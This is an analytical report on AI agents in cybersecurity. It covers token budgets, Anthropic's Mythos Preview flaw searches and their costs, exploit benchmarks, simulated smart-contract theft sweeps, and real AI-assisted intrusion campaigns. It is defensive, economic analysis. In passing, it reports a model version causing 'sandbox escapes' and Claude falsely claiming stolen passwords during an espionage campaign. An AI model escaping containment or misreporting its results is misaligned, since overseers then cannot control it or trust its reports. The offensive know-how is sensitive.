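With ten times the budget, the weaker agent completes about 1.5 times as many steps, because it usually gets stuck before the extra budget matters. The better agent completes 4.7 times as many. Using the larger budget or the better agent alone adds about three steps, but using both adds nearly 37. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because real agents sometimes recover after getting stuck and steps vary in difficulty.

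The task-by-task results of McFadyen and colleagues fit this explanation. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two separate attempts solved it. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, solved such tasks more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens per solution on only four. The gains therefore came mostly from solving tasks that older models had failed or solved unreliably, rather than from using fewer tokens.

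Time horizons give a stricter test. If a larger budget multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor, horizons would grow at the same rate from model to model at any budget. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, so the factor has been larger for newer models. However, on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, newer models did worse than their predecessors. A larger budget also adds little once a model has solved nearly everything. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of five models both levelled off before 100 million tokens, the oldest after completing few steps and the newest after completing most of them.

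When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed token budget among ten shorter attempts, newer models tended to benefit less than older ones on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, even though only one of the ten had to succeed. For the strongest models on long tasks, longer runs may therefore be a better use of extra inference compute than more runs.

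### Spending on attack and defence

If larger budgets help attackers more than defenders, cheaper computing would favour attackers. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) looked for this difference in *Beyond Success Rate*. Agents attempted 39 hacking-competition challenges as attack tasks and, as defence tasks, searched a company's security logs to answer 31 questions about two past intrusions. The researchers compared each model's score on complete runs, most of which were capped at $2.10 per task, to the score it would have had if spending had stopped at $0.80.

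| Model | Attack score, $0.80 to full budget | Defence score, $0.80 to full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 91.3% to 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% | 73.0% to 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 74.1% to 81.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra spending helps attack more reliably than defence. Two of these models fit that conclusion, but GPT-5.5 gained more on defence. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each gained little on the kind of task where they already scored above 90%, so a lack of room to improve could explain both results. The better evidence is DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had plenty of room on defence and gained nothing. In a separate run with a limit of $4.20, it still scored only 73.9%. (A fourth model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had an attack budget below $0.80, so its results cannot settle the question.)

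The defence questions are also old and public, so some models may have learned the answers in training. Without access to the logs, GPT-5.5 still earned 55% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50%. Recalling an answer takes very few tokens, which would make a larger token budget look less useful than it would be in a new investigation.

For some models, safeguards affected scores far more than the budget did. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the attack tasks, so a larger budget would not have helped. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on them at first and 87.2% after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, though other things may have changed between the two runs.

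The study supports only the conclusion that a larger token budget did little for one cheap model searching old logs. Log searches are only one part of defence, and an agent doing them has few ways to check its answer. A defender looking for flaws in their own software can test each suspected flaw and each repair, so larger budgets may help that defender about as much as they help an attacker.

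## Searching software for unknown flaws

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its owner did not intend, such as crash a server or read private files. Large programs contain many flaws that nobody has found. Many copies of one model are well suited to searching for them, because the copies can read thousands of files in parallel and a computer can check some kinds of suspected flaw without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic announced the best-known search of this kind, which used its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company gave only selected organisations access to the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar models.

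### One agent per file

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Each agent received a one-paragraph request to find a security flaw and worked on a sealed-off copy of the program, with no internet connection. It read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated this as needed. It then either reported that it had found nothing or described a flaw and gave an input that demonstrated it.

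The agents each began with a different file, because they might have found the same flaw hundreds of times if they had all started in the same place. The model had first rated every file from 1 to 5. A file that only listed fixed values got a 1, while one that handled data from the internet could get a 5. The agents started with the top-rated files and worked down. An existing tool stopped the program whenever it misused memory, which showed whether a suspected memory flaw was real. A final agent read each report and discarded flaws that were real but would affect almost nobody. Human experts checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to developers.

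The crash test is a very good verifier. Anthropic used it in an earlier search of the Firefox browser with Claude Opus 4.6, and all 112 flaws it sent to the developers were real. But the test detects only memory errors. A login page that admits the wrong person does not crash, so no automatic test can confirm that kind of flaw. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because they are easy to check, and the near-perfect accuracy applies only to those errors.

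The number of agents also changed which files were worth searching. After several hours of work on hundreds of files in FreeBSD, a free operating system, agents found a serious 17-year-old flaw. An expert with limited time might have skipped the file containing it, assuming somebody had already checked it.

### What a find costs

About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 in total. The most serious finding was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an outsider crash a machine remotely, and the runs produced several dozen others. A similar search of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

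The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but a single run chosen at random would almost certainly have missed it. As Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of finding the flaw includes all the other runs. The whole search cost up to $20,000 if that flaw is the only finding counted, or about $500 per finding if "several dozen" means about 40.

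Even $20,000 is a poor guide to what the next such flaw would cost, because it rests on a single success. If every run has the same chance, one success in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000. At $20 a run, the average cost per standout flaw would then be between about $3,600 and $800,000. Anthropic also chose which searches to describe, and the figures exclude the wages of the people who checked the reports.

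### A thousand adequate detectives

Within days, the security company AISLE disputed that such searches need an exceptional model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, on code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Each model got one request and no tools. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion weights for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

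The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model's explanation was complete, another's was nearly complete, and a third model classified the code as secure, although it had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly. On a simple exercise with harmless code that looked dangerous, several small models did better than most large ones. Fort concludes that no model is best at every security task and that the system around the model matters more than the model.

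If cheap models are good enough, someone can afford to run them on everything. Fort argues that "a thousand adequate detectives" would find more than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. His later article, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, compares the task to finding lost keys in an enormous building, where a hundred competent people can check every room. But Anthropic also ran its model a thousand times. For the same money, the choice is between many runs of a cheap model and perhaps fewer runs of an expensive one.

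One objection to AISLE's test is that it gave the models the code that contained the flaw. In a real search, the flawed function is one of thousands, and the searcher does not know which one. Fort acknowledges this and does not claim that the small models could have carried out the whole search. He argues that a good scaffold narrows the search first. A scaffold could even give the model every function in turn, so that it eventually reaches the flawed one, but this works only if the model does not also report flaws in most of the others.

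The evidence on this point is much worse for small models. After a reader reported that one of them still flagged a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. All 18 runs on the flawed version found the flaw, but 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version also reported one. Three models were wrong every time on the repaired version, so a vote among their repeated runs would not have helped. One model was right every time, but with only three runs, a model that raised a false alarm half the time would still have a 12.5% chance of doing the same.

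### False alarms over 10,000 functions

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a flaw, and a small model reads each function once and flags all ten. At 5,000 tokens per function, the scan uses 50 million tokens, which would cost $5.50 at the cheapest model's price. The cost of reviewing the results depends on how many of the 9,990 sound functions the model also flags:

| Share of sound functions flagged | False alarms | Chance that a flagged function has a flaw | Review time at 30 minutes each |
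|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 3 | 6,660 | 0.15% | 3,335 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 999 | 1% | 505 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 9% | 55 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 50% | 10 hours |

The top row uses the rate from the repaired FreeBSD code. That rate is probably too high for ordinary code, because a repaired function still looks much like a flawed one and the request implied that there was a flaw. Even at a rate of 1 in 100, most reports would be wrong. The scan costs $5.50 in every row, so an even cheaper model would save almost nothing.

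A crash test can remove most of these false alarms, but only if the agent can produce an input that triggers the flaw. This takes more skill than recognising suspicious code, so a stronger model may be worth its price here. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. A search could therefore use a cheap model to scan all the code and an expensive one to test the suspected flaws.

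### AISLE's interest and its record

AISLE offers a system built on widely available models, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model. It also has a strong record of finding real flaws. According to Fort, AISLE discovered 20 of the 23 flaws disclosed in three successive security releases of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. In one of those releases, the only flaw credited to Anthropic was one that AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws, also notes that AISLE had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it.

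This record is good evidence that experts could find serious unknown flaws without Mythos Preview. It is weaker evidence that the small models in the April test could find them, because AISLE's system has used a range of models, including Anthropic's. We also can't tell from a count of credited flaws how much each company spent on searching.

Spending also makes Anthropic's results hard to interpret. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for running the model, so much of the increase could have come from more searching.

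Carlini and colleagues describe a test in which each model got one run at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Extra runs of the older models might plausibly close that gap of a little over two to one. At the most severe grade, which means full control of the program, Mythos Preview succeeded on ten targets and the older models on none.

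### From a flaw to a working attack

An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw to gain something, such as control of the machine. Writing one is a separate skill from finding the flaw, and the differences between models are much larger:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits for the same Firefox flaws | 2 in several hundred tries | 181 |
| ExploitBench: flaws (of 41) that gave full control | 0 | 21 |
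| ExploitGym: flaws (of 898) exploited as intended | 15 | 157 |

The Firefox test left out some of the browser's protections, so these exploits would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer. If each model had about 400 tries, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 0.5% of them and Mythos Preview in 45%. At those rates, Opus 4.6 would need about 460 tries for a 90% chance of at least one success, and Mythos Preview would need four. A program can check whether an exploit works, so somebody with enough money could run the 460 tries. But they might succeed only on the easiest flaw, because the 0.5% is an average over several flaws.

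The other two tests, both described in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), are academic benchmarks built from flaws that developers have already repaired. ExploitBench uses flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A program scores each attempt on 16 capabilities, up to full control. With the standard scaffold, every model had six attempts at each flaw, and only Mythos Preview gained full control through any of them. With a private scaffold, one other model did so through two flaws.

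ExploitGym draws on a wider range of software and allows two hours per attempt, with several protections switched off. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of its flaws could give an attacker this kind of control, so Mythos Preview's 157 successes are about a quarter of those possible. Counting exploits that used a different flaw from the intended one raises the totals to 36 for Opus 4.6 and 226 for Mythos Preview.

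A score of zero on ExploitBench may only mean success is rare. But Cheng and colleagues report that the other models rarely got past the same protective layer around V8, so extra runs might fail there too.

After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, Mythos Preview had found several flaws that an attacker could reach over a network. Other defences prevented it from turning any of them into a working remote attack. It did write exploits that would work for an attacker who already had an ordinary account on the machine.

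### Tokens instead of hackers

In January 2026, some months before these results, the security researcher Sean Heelan published *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. He argues that the main limit on a group's ability to break into networks will soon be how many tokens it can process over time, not how many hackers it employs.

His evidence was an experiment with two models of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He gave them a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, and had them exploit it in six scenarios with different goals and protections. Each model got ten runs, normally limited to 30 million tokens each, which cost about $30 per run for Opus 4.5. Together they wrote more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

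The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 about three hours and 50 million tokens. The successful run cost about $50, but Heelan had four agents working in parallel and puts the true cost closer to $150. As the tasks got harder, he could still get solutions by using more tokens, until his own budget ran out.

Heelan gives two requirements for turning a task into a matter of spending tokens, and a third feature that makes it easier:

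- An agent can search for a solution without human help. It needs suitable tools, a place to experiment, and enough ability to make sensible decisions about what to try next.
- A fast and accurate automatic check can tell whether the solution works.
- The agent can do its searching offline, on a private copy of the target, and use the solution afterwards.

Writing exploits has all three features. Moving through a company's network lacks the third, because one wrong step can alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan says his experiment has little bearing on such tasks. He suggests watching whether companies manage to sell agents that run live computer systems without human staff, since mistakes there can also be impossible to undo.

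He also cautions that QuickJS has at most a tenth as much code as the equivalent part of a major browser and is much less complex. He adds that the agents got around its protections through known gaps and did not discover new general ways to defeat them, though human attackers usually work the same way.

The Firefox result supports the first of these caveats. Opus 4.6, a newer model than the one Heelan used, succeeded there only twice in several hundred tries. Using more tokens was a good substitute for experts on a small target, but it achieved very little on a large one until a better model arrived. With Mythos Preview, Heelan's prediction looks much stronger for exploit writing. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

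### The queue for repairs

Each real flaw needs a patch, which is a change to the program that removes the flaw. Much of the software in these searches is open source, and its maintainers, the people who look after a project, are often few. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws that it has reported to open-source projects. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved the totals from May:

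| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 suspected flaws, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws.

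The firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed, but that figure overstates how useful the reports are because it includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and real faults that the maintainers do not plan to fix. Judgements of severity also differ. In April, Anthropic's contractors gave 89% of 198 flaws exactly the same severity rating as the model. But in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that, among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers may know better whether an attacker can reach the faulty code.

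It is also uncertain how many flaws have been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, compared with 629 in Anthropic's summary.

The curl project, whose program transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, had trouble with false reports even before this. It used to run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report real flaws. Fort blames a flood of false reports for the bounty's end. A bounty makes it profitable to run many copies of a model carelessly. If a model can write a report for $0.10 and one report in a thousand earns $500, a sender who submits a thousand makes $400. If the maintainers take half an hour to check each report, they spend 500 hours to learn of one flaw.

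Careful searches of curl have also found few flaws that its maintainers accept so far. According to Fort, a scan with Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" flaws, but the maintainers accepted only one, which was of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Anthropic has since begun sending some findings without outside review to projects that ask for them. VulnCheck says curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

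People and other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, so few flaws were left to find, and false alarms could easily outnumber them. A tool's accuracy on rarely checked software is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the most carefully checked programs.

More filtering of findings before maintainers see them can reduce their workload. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Funding may also help. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

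### Larger searches since the summer

Searching has expanded well beyond the first experiments. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. By October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities from Glasswing between April and July. Anthropic thinks the true figure is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

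Smaller searches can also find many flaws. The security company Chainguard confirmed more than a dozen in one open-source project during a six-hour run with a Mythos model, according to The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). The models have also improved. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the November version finds flaws better than its predecessor.

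The volume of patches is straining the organisations that install them. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) notes that the number of flaws disclosed worldwide in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 in a single monthly release, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install patches. In November, outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other large organisations suggested that hurried patches were breaking systems. But Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, sees signs that the flood of patches has peaked.

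### Whether defenders gain more

Carlini and colleagues think attackers could have the advantage during the transition period, but they expect defenders to benefit more in the long run. They point to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers are now a routine part of defence, although people once feared they would mainly help attackers.

A published patch reveals where the flaw was. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview chose 40 of 100 known Linux flaws as the most promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of the more difficult exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. A machine whose owner is slow to install patches is therefore in more danger than before.

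Attackers may not have to wait for the patch. Developers often keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, but public discussions and code changes can give clues. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn these clues into exploits, which makes secrecy less useful and fast repairs more important. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). In April, its limit was 90 days plus another 45.

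So far, there is little sign that attackers are using the flaws Anthropic has found. By November, VulnCheck had traced the discovery of 442 flaws to the company and knew of attacks on only two of them. Victims do not notice or report every attack, though, and the count does not cover flaws that attackers find themselves.

A simple calculation shows why the speed of repair matters. Suppose a program has 100 unknown flaws, and an attacker's search has a 10% chance of finding each one. With no defence, the attacker finds ten on average. If a defender has already found 90 of the flaws and fixed them all, the attacker finds one on average. But if the defender has fixed just 12% of the 90, the share of Anthropic's reported flaws that maintainers had patched by November, the attacker still finds about nine.

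In that last case, finding 99 flaws instead of 90 would barely help the defender, but fixing half of the 90 would cut the attacker's average to 5.5. Repairs may help somewhat more than this, because the calculation assumes the two searches are unrelated. VulnCheck found more than 1,600 duplicates among Anthropic's findings, which suggests different searchers often find the same flaws. If so, a defender who starts by patching the flaws that are easiest to find would remove many of those an attacker is most likely to find.

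## Attacking many small targets

Sending many agents to search one large program makes sense when a single flaw is worth a lot. An attacker can instead send one agent to each of many targets and take what the weakest ones yield. This pays when:

**hit rate × value of a hit > cost per target**

An attacker breaks even when the average successful attack earns the cost per target divided by the success rate. A hacker who spends a $400 working day on each target and succeeds at one in 20 must earn more than $8,000 per success to profit. An agent that costs $2 per target and succeeds at one in 500 must earn more than $1,000, so it can profit from smaller successes even though it is 25 times less likely to succeed. Many small organisations have been fairly safe because they were not worth a skilled person's time, and cheap agents weaken that protection.

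### Unpopular software and ordinary people

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that criminals who want money concentrate on popular software because finding a flaw and writing an attack costs roughly the same however many people use the program. A program with 10,000 users may be easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times easier.

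Researchers also expect models to make each attack more profitable. Ransomware attackers, who lock a victim's files and demand payment, treat all victims alike because studying each one would take too long. A model could read a victim's files and find what that person would pay most to keep private. In a test on half a million old emails from the energy company Enron, a model correctly identified an employee who was having an affair. But processing the whole archive, which covers 150 employees, would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per person.

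Another test covered 200 browser extensions, small add-on programs with fewer than 1,000 users each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read them all for $270, or $1.35 each, and reported flaws in 54 cases. The researchers confirmed 19 flaws, three of them serious. The model cost $90 per serious flaw, but people also had to check every report. At half an hour per report, checking would take 27 hours, or nine per serious flaw, and cost far more than the model. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues concluded that such attacks were not yet profitable. Companies with millions of users pay an average of only $501 to someone who reports a flaw of this type, and a flaw in a tiny extension is probably worth much less to a criminal.

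They also argue that a model's mistakes matter little to an attacker, since losing 10% of attempts to false findings reduces income by only 10%. That holds when failed attempts take little effort to recognise, which was not the case for the extensions.

### A sweep of 2,849 smart contracts

Failed attempts are much easier to recognise with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that hold and move cryptocurrency without human approval. Anyone can copy the ledger and test an attack on the copy. If the attacker's balance is higher at the end, the attack worked, and the increase shows its value in dollars.

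On 3 October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project supported by Anthropic, ran agents in simulation against 2,849 recently created contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 made one attempt at each contract, for a total cost of $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. It found two flaws worth a total of $3,694, so the profit would have been $218, or about 8 cents per contract. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also found two flaws worth the same amount, but its tokens cost more.

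With so thin a margin, small changes in price or hit rate have a large effect on profit:

| Change to the sweep | Cost | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,476 | $3,694 | $218 |
| Price per run halved | $1,738 | $3,694 | $1,956 |
| Hit rate doubled | $3,476 | $7,388 | $3,912 |
| Price halved and hit rate doubled | $1,738 | $7,388 | $5,650 |
| Ten times as many similar contracts | $34,760 | $36,940 | $2,180 |
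| Ten runs at each of the same contracts, with no new flaws found | $34,760 | $3,694 | −$31,066 |

Halving the price of checking a contract multiplies the profit by nine, and doubling the hit rate multiplies it by 18. Checking ten times as many contracts multiplies it by only ten, and if the price rose by 7%, each extra contract would lose money on average. Checking the same contracts ten times each would break even only if it turned up about 17 more flaws of average value.

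The sweep could not have grown tenfold on that blockchain anyway, because only 23,500 of the 9.4 million contracts created there in the previous six months were standard tokens with recent trades and public source code. The researchers left out 20,651 of those because each had less than $1,000 available in the markets where a thief could sell the tokens. If an agent succeeded at one in 1,425 of these poorer contracts, as it did in the sweep, and took $1,000 each time, it would earn an average of 70 cents per contract, well below the $1.22 cost of a run. At that success rate, checking contracts that hold $100 would be profitable only if a run cost less than 7 cents.

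Cheaper runs therefore increase both the supply of targets and the profit on each one. Skipping contracts unlikely to have a flaw has a similar effect. If an attacker could discard half of the 2,849 contracts without losing either hit, the cost would halve. The supply also grows as people create new contracts, but slowly. At the rate of those six months, one month's new contracts would yield about $36 in profit. Older contracts and other blockchains would add more.

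Competition can also remove the profit, because only one thief can take the money. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. A well-meaning hacker rescued the money exposed by the other flaw. If two equally fast attackers had run the same sweep, each could have expected half the income, or $1,847, which is $1,629 less than the sweep cost.

Even without rivals, the sweep might not be profitable on average. Two hits in 2,849 runs are consistent with a true rate from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 12,000, or a cost of roughly $480 to $14,000 per hit. The $218 profit also leaves out wages, and would cover little of an engineer's time. The agents started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, far more than an ordinary thief would have, although some attackers can briefly borrow what they need.

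On the other hand, a sweep this small would probably miss rare, very valuable flaws. If one contract in 100,000 had a flaw worth $1 million, such flaws would add $10 to the expected income per contract, but a sweep of 2,849 contracts would have a 97% chance of finding none.

### Better models take more money

The same researchers built SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. To rule out thefts the models might have read about in training, they looked separately at 34 later ones. Three models together succeeded at 19 of these and took $4.6 million in simulation, 92% of it from two contracts. This total doesn't show how much a real attacker would profit, because the researchers already knew that every contract had a flaw, and an attacker would also have to pay to search contracts that had none.

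A better model can succeed more often and gain more from each success. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both succeeded against one of the contracts, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 also attacked other places with the same flaw. Xiao and colleagues also found that the newest models gained less from repeated runs than models from a year earlier.

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported a rerun using 12 thefts from 2026, with each model given eight tries at each contract. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. On one contract, every other model failed all eight tries. The $35 million can't be compared with the earlier $4.6 million because the contracts were different.

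A few contracts holding large sums probably make up most of the new total as well. One of the 12 belonged to Truebit, which lost $26.2 million in the real theft, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors*. Only Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 could exploit that contract in the test. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the money taken by successive models has been doubling every 0.7 months, but a trend in such totals can depend on whether a model exploits one or two particular contracts.

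For a large sweep, a cheaper model may still be the better choice. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), another test on smart contracts, DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% on attack tasks at $0.37 per case, and Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at $4.45. If success rates in a sweep matched those scores, DeepSeek V4 would find 13% fewer flaws than Opus 4.7 for 92% less money. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost even more, at $14.92 per case, but scored only 20.2%.

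But agents that score well on a benchmark may still fail against other targets. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that five agents, given six hours each on 22 real thefts, produced no profitable attacks in 110 attempts. The best agent had scored 61.1% on an existing set of selected tasks. The agents often gave up after repeated failures or could not combine the many steps that a real theft required. They may have done so much worse than the agents on SCONE-bench because the contracts or scaffolds were different.

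### More thefts from smaller targets

Real cryptocurrency thefts fit the prediction that attackers will go after more small targets. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) counts 207 thefts in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier, while the total stolen fell from $2.3 billion to $972 million. Flaws in smart contracts accounted for 125 of the thefts. The median loss was about $219,000, still over 100 times what the average flaw in the October sweep was worth, but such records may rarely include thefts of a thousand dollars.

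Attackers are also robbing more old contracts. The security company CertiK counted 73 thefts in six months from contracts that were at least a year old, compared with 45 in all of 2025, according to an article republished by LCX. Cheaper searches for flaws would lead to more of these thefts, because they make it worthwhile to recheck neglected code. But CertiK investigator Natalie Newson cautions that it is hard to prove an attacker used AI.

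A few large thefts still account for most of the money stolen. Two in April, which TRM Labs links to North Korea, took about $577 million. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports that the attackers appear to have used AI to choose targets and design the attacks. Well-funded groups can therefore use the same tools on rich targets that others use on small ones.

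### Six hundred firewalls

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, describes how a Russian-speaking individual or small group with little skill broke into more than 600 weakly protected FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. These devices are firewalls, which control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The criminal campaign ran from 11 January to 18 February 2026, averaging about 15 devices a day.

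The group got into the devices through login pages that the owners had left open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second check such as a code from a phone. AWS saw no sign that the group used any flaw in the devices. From the devices, the group entered several organisations' internal networks and copied complete databases of account credentials. It also targeted backup systems, which criminals often do before using ransomware.

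The group mostly failed against well-defended targets. Its notes record repeated failures because owners had repaired the software or closed the way in, and they describe one victim's most important systems as "well-protected". When a network did not match the AI's plan, the group could not work out an alternative and moved on to easier targets. This made sense for an attacker with a long list of targets, because trying the next one takes very little effort.

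AWS rates the group's own skill as low to medium and says a campaign this large would previously have needed a bigger and more skilled team. AWS could study the group closely because the attackers had left their plans, tools and stolen data on a publicly accessible server. But AWS does not report how many devices they tried, what they spent or what they earned, so the hit rate and the cost per target are unknown.

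### Thirty chosen targets

A campaign from the previous autumn used AI on fewer, more valuable targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Human operators chose the targets, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The group relied mostly on ordinary, freely available security tools.

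Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff can attack five to ten times as many targets. Attacking thousands would require removing most of the remaining human work. Part of that work was checking Claude's results, because it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries.

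Small groups and individuals have since run similar operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One French-speaking activist got inside at least 14 of 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics. Another attacker found one approach that worked and tried versions of it on about thirty AI companies in four days, but failed to reach the unreleased Claude model it wanted. A third operation searched 1.8 million phone apps for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code.

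Some of these attackers did not pay for their computing. The activist worked for a month on stolen keys, so the model's legitimate customers were billed for the use. When tokens are free, almost any successful attack is profitable, and the limits become the attacker's time, the risk of arrest and how quickly somebody notices the theft.

### What AI added to ordinary scanning

Criminals were scanning the internet and trying common passwords long before language models existed. An ordinary script that does this costs far less to run than an agent, so the count of 600 firewalls is weak evidence that AI made the campaign possible. AI's contribution is clearer in the work around the logins, where it wrote the group's many tools, sorted the stolen settings and planned what to do inside each network. The tools were crude and broke in unusual conditions, but the group probably could not have written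 them all itself.

The work inside a network is also where AI can cut attackers' costs most. A script repeats the same steps everywhere, but every organisation's network is different, so attackers used to need a skilled person for each one. A model can adapt to some of those differences at a low cost per target. The FortiGate group's failures show that the models and scaffold it used could not adapt to all of them.

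Anthropic goes further in its 2026 account, saying that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. The activist's campaign partly supports this. With Claude's help, one person developed an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in website software and used it successfully on at least four sites. But Anthropic selected its most notable cases, and it also says that the attacks were of familiar kinds and that their cost is what has changed. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) similarly found that most criminal use of AI added to existing methods rather than replacing them.

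A broader sample also gives only limited support. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity. The users' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of Anthropic's risk score, but the score measures how worrying the activity looked, not whether the attacks succeeded. Only 54 of the users asked a model to help them move through a network after breaking in, while 560 used one to develop malicious software.

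The attacks therefore depended on skill as well as scale. The models supplied a moderate amount of skill, and running them cheaply let attackers apply it to many more targets. Where that skill was not enough, as at the well-defended networks, almost no attacks succeeded, and trying more targets like them would not have helped.

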